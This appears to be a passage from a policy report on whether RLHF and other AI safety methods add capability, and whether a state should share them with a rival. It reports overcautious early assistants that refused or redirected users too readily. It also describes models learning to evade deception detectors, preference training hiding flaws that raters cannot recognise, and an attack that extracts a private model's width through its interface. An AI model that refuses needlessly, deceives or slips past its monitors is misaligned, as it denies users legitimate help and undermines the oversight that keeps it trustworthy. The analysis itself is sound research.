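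The researchers then compared the models before and after RLHF on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. Small models did markedly worse after RLHF. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on every test except a trivia quiz when the prompt included no worked examples. When the prompt included a few, RLHF made no difference to their scores.

The same pattern held for programming. Bai and colleagues took models with extra training on Python code and gave them RLHF based on ordinary conversations that contained almost no code. The large models became better at writing short programs, while the small ones became worse. But the gain was modest, and putting a few examples of code in the prompt of a model without RLHF helped slightly more.

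The smaller models may have done worse partly because crowdworkers had mostly rated answers by the 52-billion-parameter model, so the smaller models had to learn from text unlike their own. Xie and colleagues found a comparable effect four years later when they let models rewrite safety examples in their own words. Large models also keep old skills better when they learn new ones. Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone could mislead. RLHF improved the large model's performance, but a developer who tested it only on a small model would have expected a decline.

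Training for helpfulness conflicted with training for harmlessness. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Some early versions of the assistant recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to too much harmlessness training, because a refusal is easy to learn and hard to improve on. InstructGPT had no harmlessness training, since Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when they rated training examples. The usefulness that RLHF added therefore came mainly from helpfulness training, and it was constrained by harmlessness training, which a safety official would care about most.

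### Three meanings of "more capable"

RLHF could have made these models more capable by giving them new abilities, by making their existing abilities easier to use, or by turning them into products that people would pay for. The evidence differs for each.

The language models of 2022 show little sign of new abilities. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) compared the percentage of correct answers from GPT-3 and InstructGPT on a task that involved removing offensive words from a sentence.

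| Model size (parameters, approximate) | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 175 billion | 38.5 | 35.6 |

Model size made a large difference and preference training made almost none. The 2.9-point gap at the largest size is small enough to be chance. The results on worked examples and code prompts fit this, because a good prompt gave the model without RLHF the same benefit that RLHF gave the trained one. Bai and colleagues also noticed that a model's reward during training rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. They speculated that as long as this holds, the model is concentrating on some of its existing behaviours rather than acquiring new ones.

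The evidence that RLHF made existing abilities easier to reach is much stronger. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 could answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, but needed more careful prompting than InstructGPT. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before a user's request. With the best text they found, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time, down from 85%. RLHF therefore made less difference to what the model could do for an expert willing to work on prompts, as a military or intelligence service would be, than for members of the public.

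Preference training also made the models easier to sell, which standard tests barely measure. Only about 18% of OpenAI customers' requests were questions with short, checkable answers, while 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests but did much better on customers' tasks. Measured by those tests, the change in capability, ΔC, would have been negative even though the method greatly increased the product's value. Across many models, human preference rankings rise with general ability, but people preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size with the same underlying knowledge.

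### Did it speed up AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, at the end of November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, the fastest growth of any consumer application until then. Critics of RLHF research argue that safety researchers helped start a commercial race.

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the end of 2020. He replied in January 2023 with *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He argued that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, because training on good demonstrations worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it once it did matter. He saw it as a necessary first step, since ideas such as having AI systems help people judge other AI systems rely on the same machinery. He also thought that holding back would have let people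 underestimate AI for longer, leading to a more abrupt jump later. In a later footnote, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

One critic in the comments estimated that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and attributed most of its success to RLHF. He also argued that Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI, was the only other laboratory to build its own RLHF system between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because its chat interface was free and simple, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He estimated that AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks,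 partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into the most advanced systems.

Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share four to eight weeks at the low end. If Christiano is right about the interface, RLHF's share is close to zero. The two sides disagree less about how much ChatGPT mattered than about whether a chatbot without RLHF would have done as well.

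The closest thing to a test of how much preference training helped is a comparison of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the older one to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and the newer one with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano thought the newer one was only modestly better. But both models learned from human ratings, so the comparison is between two ways of using ratings and can't show how a chatbot would have done without them. The two models may also have been trained on different data.

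Ouyang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, and the result counts against Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well. People preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model that had gone through only the first training step, learning from demonstrations. That is a large gap in quality, but the comparison did not measure how many users or investors the weaker model would have lost.

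The critic's other example was Bing's chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved erratically after Microsoft released it in February 2023. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that the result was not commercially viable. He was an outsider guessing about the training, and other commenters replied that Sydney also repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not, which suggests Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

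Later critics have objected more to Christiano's reasoning than to his numbers. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that advancing capabilities does much more harm than it appears to, even if others would soon do the same. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits could not count for much either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner still matters. That is fair, but it applies to the commercial effects as well as the safety ones. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, extends the criticism to much of alignment work, which he thinks speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

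The experiments show that RLHF made models much easier to use at a small cost. They cannot show how much sooner investors put money into AI because of it. Nobody can observe the market without ChatGPT, and the estimates in weeks rest on guesses about total investment. The dispute is also about the pace of the whole field, while a state weighing an exchange with a rival cares more about the gap between the two. A method that everyone adopts at the same time does not change that gap. In this case the gap closed quickly. OpenAI published its InstructGPT paper in March 2022, and a year later the Chinese company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot and listed RLHF among its techniques.

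### How developers train models now

Developers have since changed where the judgements come from and how they use them. First, they let a model do some of the judging, which removes the need for large amounts of human labelling. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, started with models trained on human feedback for helpfulness alone, then trained them to be harmless using feedback from an AI system following written principles. This split helps because the helpfulness stage does most to make a model useful, and the harmlessness stage can be done separately afterwards.

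The second change, direct preference optimisation, removed the reward model. Researchers at Stanford published it in 2023. The RLHF objective without its γ term has an exact solution, in which the best model gives each answer the probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the model itself:

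r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for any two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels out when they are compared. A developer can therefore use this expression in the preference formula in place of a reward model's scores and train the language model directly on the comparisons. This takes less computing and avoids the instability of reinforcement learning. Meta used the method for Llama 3 in 2024 and Alibaba used it for Qwen 2.5, so American and Chinese developers were working from the same published idea.

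The third change was to use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programs that can be tested. A simple checker replaces the reward model, so no one's preferences are involved. In its January 2025 report on R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek said that training on checkable problems alone raised one model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from about 16% to more than 70%. This comes close to giving the model a new ability, although much of the gain from this kind of training comes from models learning to make good use of a longer chain of thought.

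Developers still use preference training. DeepSeek's final stage for R1 used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness alongside the checkable tasks. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 describes a similar combination of fixed rules, AI judges and a reward model trained on human preferences. Both kinds of training use much of the same infrastructure, because in both a language model produces many answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards the higher-scoring ones. According to Christiano, OpenAI's first language-model project with RLHF required significant new infrastructure, and a developer that has built such a system for preferences can reuse much of it for mathematics. This reusable infrastructure may be the most lasting capability externality of RLHF, though no published experiment has measured it.

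### What a rival would still gain

A leading Chinese developer would gain almost nothing from the general recipe for preference training, which has been public since 2022 and is already part of its work. The parts that laboratories keep private would be more valuable to it.

The choice of training data mattered. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks instead of on their customers' requests. The resulting models did slightly worse than the one that had only imitated demonstrations, while InstructGPT did much better than that model. A fairly small set of prompts from real users, with careful rankings of the answers, made the difference. A rival that received a set like this, covering work such as professional software development, would save the time and cost of collecting one. Bai and colleagues published their helpfulness comparisons, but Anthropic's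 models have changed a great deal since 2022.

Practical know-how about preference training would also help a competitor. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, so they used a 6-billion-parameter one instead. Bai and colleagues could not get stable training on one of their code models and left it out. They also found that reward models become less reliable at high scores, so they had crowdworkers interact with their latest models and retrained every week or so. Details like these save a competitor months of failed runs, and companies now publish fewer of them. Sets of tasks with checkable answers are probably even more useful to a competitor, because training on them raises ability more directly.

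Comparison data would also disclose capability. Each comparison contains two answers from a model, so a rival with tens of thousands of them could judge how good the model was, even if the sender had removed the model's name. Written principles like those in *Constitutional AI* reveal far less, because they describe how a model should behave and contain none of its answers.

### Whose preferences

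The three steps work the same way whatever the contractors prefer. Ouyang and colleagues used contractors who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. The researchers described the result as alignment to that group's preferences and did not claim that these were the right ones. The training also did not make the model safe in every respect. When a user asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced far more of it than GPT-3 did, because it was better at following instructions.

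A government can use the same steps to make a model follow the official line. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's R1 avoids questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square or repeats the official position. It does so even when people outside China run the published model on their own computers, so the behaviour is in the model's parameters and not only in a filter on DeepSeek's website. Further training can remove such behaviour. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on about 300 subjects it had identified as censored, and released the new version as R1 1776.

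## Reasons to share or withhold a safety method that improves performance

Preference training reached Chinese companies without any agreement between governments, because a developer that used it had a better product to sell. Few safety measures spread that way. A developer that spends another month testing a model, or trains it to refuse more requests, loses time or performance. This loss is called an alignment tax, and a competitor that skips the measure gets ahead. If a method makes the model more useful as well as safer, the tax is negative, and a developer would adopt the method for profit alone. A government could take this as a good reason either to share such a method with a rival or to withhold it.

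### The claim that alignment pays for itself

AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, made this argument to American policymakers in early 2025 in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*. Many of them associated "safety" with paperwork and lost market share. AE Studio replied that the leading laboratories use RLHF because competition requires it, whatever they think about the dangers of AI. Its analogy was the F-16 fighter. Military leaders at first dismissed the designers' preference for a light, agile aircraft as naïve, but air forces around the world later bought the plane because it won fights, whether or not they shared the designers' theories. If safety methods can spread for the same reason, nobody has to persuade or compel companies to adopt them.

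The F-16 analogy works less well as an argument for sharing with a rival. The United States decides which air forces may buy the F-16 because the plane is good. AE Studio also urges the American government to treat alignment research as a strategic advantage, and states usually keep such advantages to themselves.

The ten methods that AE Studio lists as evidence vary in how well they support the claim. Aligner, a small add-on model that corrects a larger model's answers, supports it well because it made those answers more helpful, harmless and honest. Another method improves mathematical reasoning by marking each step of a solution right or wrong. A third has a model generate, recombine and refine candidate plans until it finds a good one. These two improve problem-solving, but it is hard to see what harm they prevent, and Ren and colleagues would probably call their inclusion safetywashing.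 Averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF, also on the list, reduces the performance lost to alignment training but does not produce a net gain. AE Studio concedes that not every alignment technique will improve performance.

### Which part of the method pays

Preference training rewards both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflicted in Anthropic's experiments. If a developer told its raters to reward helpful answers and ignore whether they were harmful, the model would probably perform no worse, and it might perform better because it would no longer refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. On this view, RLHF's helpfulness training improves performance while its refusal training reduces it, and the gain hides the loss, so RLHF as a whole doesn't count as a safety method that improves performance.

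Helpfulness can reasonably be counted as part of alignment, since a model that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned. But under that definition, a trained model that is more useful than the raw one is bound to look more aligned too. Comparing the two therefore gives little evidence about the behaviour that worries governments, such as helping someone build a weapon.

The same difficulty arises with methods for AI agents. A developer can make an agent stop before each action and think through the consequences. Checking whether the plan will work makes the agent more capable, and also checking whether it will hurt anyone makes it safer but slightly slower. Both checks use almost the same method, so a rival that received it could run the first and leave out the second.

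If a safety method improves performance, a rival state would adopt the whole method without enforcement only if nobody could remove the safety and keep the performance. Otherwise, it would adopt only the part that improves performance. Some researchers hope to build agents that understand other people by including those people's interests in their own goals, so that an agent without this concern would also lack the social skill. But confidence tricksters understand their victims very well without caring about them, which suggests that concern and social skill can be separated in humans.

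A safety method that improves performance may still not be worth its cost if spending the same money on more computing power would improve performance more. A profit-seeking developer would then skip the method, so its alignment tax would be positive in the only sense that affects the developer's decision.

A more troubling objection is that preference training may hide failures. It steers a model away from behaviour that raters recognise as bad, so faults they can't recognise remain in a model that now looks well behaved. RLHF does add some safety, since it makes current models less willing to explain how to make anthrax. But a rival that adopted such a method might gain a better model and trust it more than it should.

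### What a rival would adopt unasked

The argument for sharing starts from the limited ability of one great power to compel another. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that the two countries can now reach binding, enforceable agreements. He expects each to act on safety only where it sees its own interest. If a safety method improves performance, Chinese companies have a commercial reason to adopt it without a treaty or inspections. If the method also makes an accident less likely, every country the accident could affect benefits, including the one that shared the method.

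Methods that reduce performance are safer to share, but the recipient has less reason to use them. For example, the United States could share the blunt refusal training that Huang and colleagues tested without strengthening anyone, but few companies would accept the loss of reasoning ability. Such a method could still be useful to a rival whose government required companies to use it. Chinese regulators already make developers register and test their models, although Sheehan notes that the early rules were mainly meant to control online information.

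The performance gain that makes companies want a safety method is also a reason to withhold it, because sharing the method could improve a rival's models. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, describes the worry that cooperation even on safety could strengthen China's position in the technological competition and give it capabilities it might one day use against the United States and its allies. One of its examples is RLHF, which can train a model towards any government's values.

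A state might also share a safety method because it improves performance. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself, because each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. In such a bargain, a safety method that improves performance is worth more than one that doesn't, since the improvement is part of what the leader offers. But if the rewards for being first are high, whether rivals can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them. Sheehan opposes a different bargain, in which China would do more on safety if the United States loosened its limits on chips. He thinks safety work done as a reluctant concession would fail. A promise to forgo a technology could also fail if nobody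 can check that it is being kept.

### Sharing as a change of date

A rival has good reason to look for any method it would be glad to receive, and Chinese laboratories employ very able researchers. If a rival would have found a private method by itself within a few months, sharing it does little more than give the rival the method sooner.

RAND accepts that this is partly true but argues that a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. The two claims are compatible, because the first is about how long the transfer matters and the second is about how much it matters during that time.

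It is tempting to conclude that early discovery makes sharing harmless, but a short interval shrinks the benefit along with the cost. Let b be the value to the leader, per month, of the rival's models being safer, and c the cost per month of their being more capable. If the rival would otherwise have found the method after T months, sharing is worth

T(b − c)

A smaller T brings the result closer to zero but never turns a loss into a gain. RAND argues that c may be very large in some months. If progress is very fast in those months, they are probably dangerous too, and b would also rise.

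The formula assumes that the rival would have found the whole method at once. If the method has a part that pays and a part that only protects, the rival's companies will look much harder for the first. Write T_c for the time they would need to find the performance gain alone and T_s for the time they would need to find the safety gain. Sharing is then worth

T_s b − T_c c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader gains b = 1 for each month the rival has the safety part of the method early, and loses c = 2 for each month it has the performance part early. If the rival would have found both parts on its own after three months, sharing leaves the leader worse off by 3. If it would have found the performance part after three months but the safety part only after twelve, sharing leaves the leader better off by 6. The prospect of independent discovery is therefore a good argument for sharing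 when the rival is neglecting the safety part, and a weak one otherwise. The argument holds only if the rival uses the safety part once it receives it.

Sharing can also free up some of the rival's computing power for another project. Chinese laboratories have much less computing power than their competitors because of American chip controls, so they would value the saving more.

### Putting a price on the exchange

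Sheehan writes that if an intervention would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. He proposes this rule of thumb for exchanges about testing for dangerous capabilities, but it also applies to any method that has both effects.

The 25% gain in safety and the 2% gain in capability measure different things, so the leader has to convert both into its own losses before it can compare them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident with the rival's AI would cause the leader a loss of 100, in whatever unit it uses, and has a 10% chance of happening over some period. The expected loss is 10. A method that makes the rival's models 25% safer lowers the chance to 7.5% and the expected loss to 7.5, so the leader gains 2.5. Suppose also that the 2% gain in capability shortens the leader's lead by half a month, and that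 each month of lead is worth 3. The leader loses 1.5, so sharing brings a net gain of 1.

Now suppose that the rival uses its models in riskier ways because they are safer, and the chance of an accident rises to 11%. The expected harm is then 11, 1 more than before the exchange. The leader has still lost half a month of lead, which counts for 1.5, so the net loss is 2.5.

| After the exchange (invented numbers) | Chance of an accident | Change in accident cost | Cost of lost lead | Net result for the leader |
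|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival uses its models as before | 10% to 7.5% | −2.5 | 1.5 | +1 |
| Rival uses them somewhat more boldly | 10% to 8.5% | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Rival uses them much more boldly | 10% to 11% | +1 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Rival was already careful, uses them as before | 2% to 1.5% | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

In this example, the leader stops gaining once the rival gives up one of the 2.5 percentage points of added safety. That is a fairly thin margin for a method with a ratio of more than twelve to one. The ratio leaves out how dangerous the rival was to begin with, as the last row shows. Cutting a small risk by a quarter helps little, so the leader gains most from sharing the same method with a careless rival.

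The result also depends on the value assigned to a month's lead. If that value were 5 instead of 3, the first row would come to zero. An official who thinks the race will soon be decided would set it much higher and share almost nothing. One who expects the race to continue indefinitely would set it lower.

The inputs are also hard to measure. The "25% safer" figure would come from the leader's tests on its own models, which are only a rough guide to the rival's. Nobody has a reliable way to convert a fall in harmful answers on a test into a fall in the chance of an international accident. Sheehan's rule is still a useful filter because it makes officials consider both effects, but it doesn't account for what the rival will do next.

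### Bolder use of safer models

Risk compensation means using a safer technology more boldly, which cancels some or all of the safety gain. RAND describes safety technology as seatbelts and brakes that might help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". A government that trusts its models more will use them in more civilian and military roles where failure matters. RAND thinks this could harm the United States by making China a more formidable competitor, by putting slightly safer but still unreliable systems into military roles where they could start a crisis, or by leading to an accident that spreads beyond China's borders. The first would harm the United States even if the technology worked perfectly.

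Bolder behaviour usually reduces the benefit of seatbelts and bicycle helmets without eliminating it. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains why AI may be different. The app lets users explore a model, built by Robert Trager and four colleagues, of companies competing to develop a risky technology. Each company can have a more capable system if it accepts a higher chance of disaster. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, so companies can either keep their old performance and be safer, or increase performance to beat their competitors. In the model, competition can lead companies to give up the entire safety gain for more performance.

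How much of the safety gain remains depends on how cautious the companies already were. A company that cares little about safety may already be pushing performance as far as it can. In that case it can't trade the extra safety for more performance, so the breakthrough reduces risk. A fairly cautious company has been holding performance back, and a small safety gain encourages it to hold back less. Modeling Cooperation therefore concludes that safety improvements may help most where developers are careless, and that only very large improvements are sure to help where developers are careful.

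The model leaves out safety improvements that raise the performance limit itself, as a method with a negative alignment tax would. Modeling Cooperation expects such improvements to cause some risk compensation, though probably less than among companies working far below the limit. So a careless rival, the best recipient for an ordinary safety method, is a somewhat worse recipient for one that also improves performance.

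Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, applied similar reasoning to states that may deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. They found that when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or even reverse the effect of making those technologies safer.

A simpler case with one state and invented numbers shows how a reversal happens. The state can deploy a cautious version of a technology, with a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a 30% chance of winning a race, or a bold version, with a 12% chance of disaster and a 50% chance of winning. A disaster costs it A and losing the race costs it L. For a version with disaster chance d and winning chance w, the expected cost is

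dA + (1 − d − w)L

Suppose A is 100 and L is 30. The cautious version has an expected cost of 22.4 and the bold one 23.4, so the state chooses the cautious one, which has a 2% chance of disaster. A rival then gives the state a method that cuts the bold version's chance of disaster by a quarter, from 12% to 9%. This lowers the bold version's expected cost to 21.3, so the state switches to it. The chance of disaster rises from 2% to 9%, even though the method made the bold version safer.

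The state prefers the bold version whenever

d_bold − d_cautious < (w_bold − w_cautious) · L / (A − L)

With these numbers, the state switches to the bold version once that version's chance of disaster is below about 10.6%. A method that cut the chance from 12% to 1% would also make the state switch, but the danger would end up lower than it started. If the harm from losing the race were 50 instead of 30, the threshold would be 22%, so the state would already be using the bold version and the same 25% improvement would reduce the risk from 12% to 9%. Bitter enemies take more risk to begin with, so a safety gain is less likely to backfire between them.

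Modeling Cooperation describes a net rise in danger as an edge case that needs restrictive assumptions and is highly unlikely in practice. The example with two versions produces this reversal easily because the state has to choose one version or the other, and a state that could choose something in between would move less far. Commercial developers can usually adjust their speed by degrees, so for them the safety benefit seems likelier to be partly eroded than reversed. A decision to connect a model to a weapons system or a power grid is closer to an either-or choice.

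Fear of a shared disaster may also help restrain competitors. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that face the same hazard and choose how fast to advance. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a low risk can sustain perpetual racing, while a high risk rules it out. If that holds between states, a method that made AI moderately safer could remove a reason to slow down.

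Theory sometimes favours sharing, however. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also examines what happens when the lagging state catches up. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids a risky technology until it has caught up, so helping it would raise the danger. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is close behind, it takes less care over safety to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls once it catches up. In that second case, even the capability that leaks with a safety method could make the leader safer, although its lead would shrink.

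*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this idea some support, but the evidence is weak for this purpose. The finding came from exploratory analysis that the researchers had not registered in advance, and the race was short and simplified. The danger also fell on the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster with advanced AI could affect everyone.

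### Why the Soviet Union got the locks and Pakistan did not

The United States faced this choice with permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons. It explained them to the Soviet Union but withheld the technology from China and Pakistan in later decades. The case for sharing seems to have been at least as strong in those later decades, since an unauthorised launch by any nuclear state would be a disaster. In a 2024 study of when states help rivals secure their nuclear weapons, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined whether the technology and the ties between each side's experts could explain the difference.

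Sharing the simple early locks on nuclear weapons mostly meant sharing the idea that a weapon should need a code, and Soviet engineers could build their own version. Later locks were built deeper into the warhead, so a useful explanation of them risked revealing something about the warhead itself.

Safety methods for AI may go through a similar change. The idea of training a model on human comparisons of its outputs can be explained in a paragraph, and a competent laboratory can work out the rest. A current laboratory's full procedure, including its data, reward models and schedule, is closely tied to the model it was built for. A government following the example of the 1960s would share the idea early and leave the engineering to the rival, but it would gain less safety this way if most of the safety comes from the engineering.

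RAND reports that American policymakers worried about risk compensation in Pakistan. They feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, increasing risk overall. The last step of the worked example above describes the same effect with AI models. The Soviet Union could not have raised readiness as much if it already kept many weapons ready to use, much like the company that is already at its performance limit. This comparison is only suggestive, because no one can observe how the Cold War would have gone without the locks.

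RAND also stresses personal contact. American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before the question of sharing locks arose, while a lack of earlier engagement impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the United States and China pursued scientific cooperation after the political opening of the early 1970s, and that work on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon followed. China was a latecomer and eager to learn. The two countries therefore had some scientific contact, but presumably not over the security of weapons.

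Such ties are easier to lose than to build. The two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks (NTI, 2026). Experts from both countries still meet unofficially, and did so at the centre in late July 2026. For AI, RAND advised starting this kind of contact before either side has a particular method to share, and on subjects that reveal little.

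## What interpretability tools and findings give away

Interpretability looks like a good subject for that kind of early contact, because explaining how a model works doesn't change the model. A laboratory could share interpretability software, a description of a method, findings about a model that anyone can download, or findings about a model that it keeps private. Findings about a private model can disclose a good deal about it, but the other three disclose very little. Researchers have argued since at least 2023 about the separate question of whether sharing any of this also transfers capability.

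### What the tools do and what access they need

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, that every layer updates. The last layer turns the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to choose the next token. The length of the activation is the model's hidden dimension, or width.

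The simplest interpretability tool is a probe. Researchers collect a model's activations on examples they have labelled, such as true and false statements, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also works on new examples, the activations contain information about the label, although the model may not use it.

A probe finds only what researchers thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels, by learning a large collection of directions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and rewriting each activation h as a sum of a few of them. Training minimises

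‖h − Σ aᵢfᵢ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate each direction most strongly and name it, for example, "the Golden Gate Bridge". They call these named directions features. Circuit tracing maps how features in early layers strengthen or weaken those in later layers until the model produces its answer. Researchers check the map by changing a feature partway through the computation to see whether the answer changes as predicted.

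A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, comes from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which summarises experiments on its Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say it, now or later. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, defines it through a matrix for each layer ℓ:

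J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ ]

The matrix J_ℓ is the average effect, across a thousand prompts, that a small change in the activation at layer ℓ has on the final activation at the same token and later ones. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own last step to get a ranked list of words. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ, and its output becomes hard to interpret in the early layers.

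In one test, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" partway through the computation, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

| Tool | What it produces | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Evidence that activations contain a particular kind of information | Activations and labelled examples |
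| Sparse autoencoder | A list of features | Activations from a very large amount of text |
| Circuit tracing | A map of how features lead to an answer | Activations, parameters and the ability to edit a computation midway |
| Jacobian lens | Words that the model is disposed to say | Activations, gradients (the derivatives in the formula) and the last layer's parameters |

Interpretability tools generally need access to a model's internals, such as its parameters and activations. Companies that sell access to a model through an interface don't normally give customers these. A rival that received the tools could therefore study its own models and those with published parameters, but not the sender's private ones.

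### Software and methods

Sharing interpretability software saves the recipient engineering time, but for the Jacobian lens, most of that saving is already available to everyone. Anthropic released an open-source implementation, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open-weight models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model, and Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on another. A government that handed over this public code would transfer nothing new.

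A laboratory's internal version of the tools is more sensitive. Its engineers have probably written the code for one architecture and one arrangement of computers, so it could show a competitor how both are laid out. The files that the tools produce can also reveal a private model's width, even with every model name removed. Each feature in a sparse autoencoder is a list of numbers whose length equals the width, and J_ℓ is a square matrix whose sides equal the width, so anyone who opened the file could find the width by counting.

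A method needs no file at all. A competent laboratory could write its own Jacobian lens from the formula above, and competing companies already discuss methods openly. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out a shared research agenda, and their co-authors included staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as several universities. (Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations.)

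Interpretability methods can help a developer build better models because they are partly debugging tools. If engineers could reliably detect whether a network had learned a concept, they could adjust its training and check the result much faster. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) lists this as one of three ways interpretability could advance capability. The others are insights that directly improve a model and findings that give someone else an idea for improving one.

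Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens also led to a training method, which it calls counterfactual reflection training. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. The researchers trained a model on the answers it would give if someone interrupted it during a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. It then behaved dishonestly less often in those tasks, even though they had never trained its behaviour there. After the training, the lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" while the model worked, and removing the corresponding internal patterns largely reversed the improvement. Like preference training, the method would probably work just as well with another government's principles.

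Sharing a detection method can also make it less reliable. If a developer trains a model until a deception detector stops raising alarms, the model may learn to avoid that detector while still deceiving in ways it doesn't cover. Hobbhahn and Chan compare this to leaking a test set, and suggest keeping some safety tests in reserve. A rival might do this without meaning any harm, by treating the detector's score as a target. The sender would then have a weaker tool for judging the rival's models, and perhaps a false impression that they were safe.

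### Findings about a public model

When a laboratory reports how an open-weight model works, it reveals what its researchers are able to find out, but nothing about its own private models. Anyone with enough computing power can download the parameters and check the result, so open models are a natural subject for shared research. Many of the strongest ones are Chinese. In April 2025 the American company Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek's R1 and published them, without any agreement between governments.

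When outsiders study an open model, capability may transfer to the model's developer. Goodfire's researchers could see R1's internal features, but DeepSeek also knows how it trained the model and on what data. If outsiders find the cause of a recurring mistake, DeepSeek is in the best position to fix it. An American laboratory that publishes its studies of Chinese models is therefore, to some extent, doing free quality control for a competitor, as a Chinese laboratory would be if it did the same with Meta's or Google's open models.

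Findings on public models may also apply to private ones. Nanda's partial replication on an open-weight model suggests that some of what Anthropic found in Claude is common to language models. A rival could therefore learn about a closed model's general structure by studying an open one, without anyone sharing anything.

### How much an ordinary interface reveals

How much a finding about a private model gives away depends partly on what outsiders can already work out. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) measured this for a model's width, which developers usually keep secret. OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's size and architecture from its technical report, citing competition and safety.

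Their method relies on the last layer. If g is the final activation, with h numbers, and W is the matrix that converts it into token scores, then the scores are

z = W g

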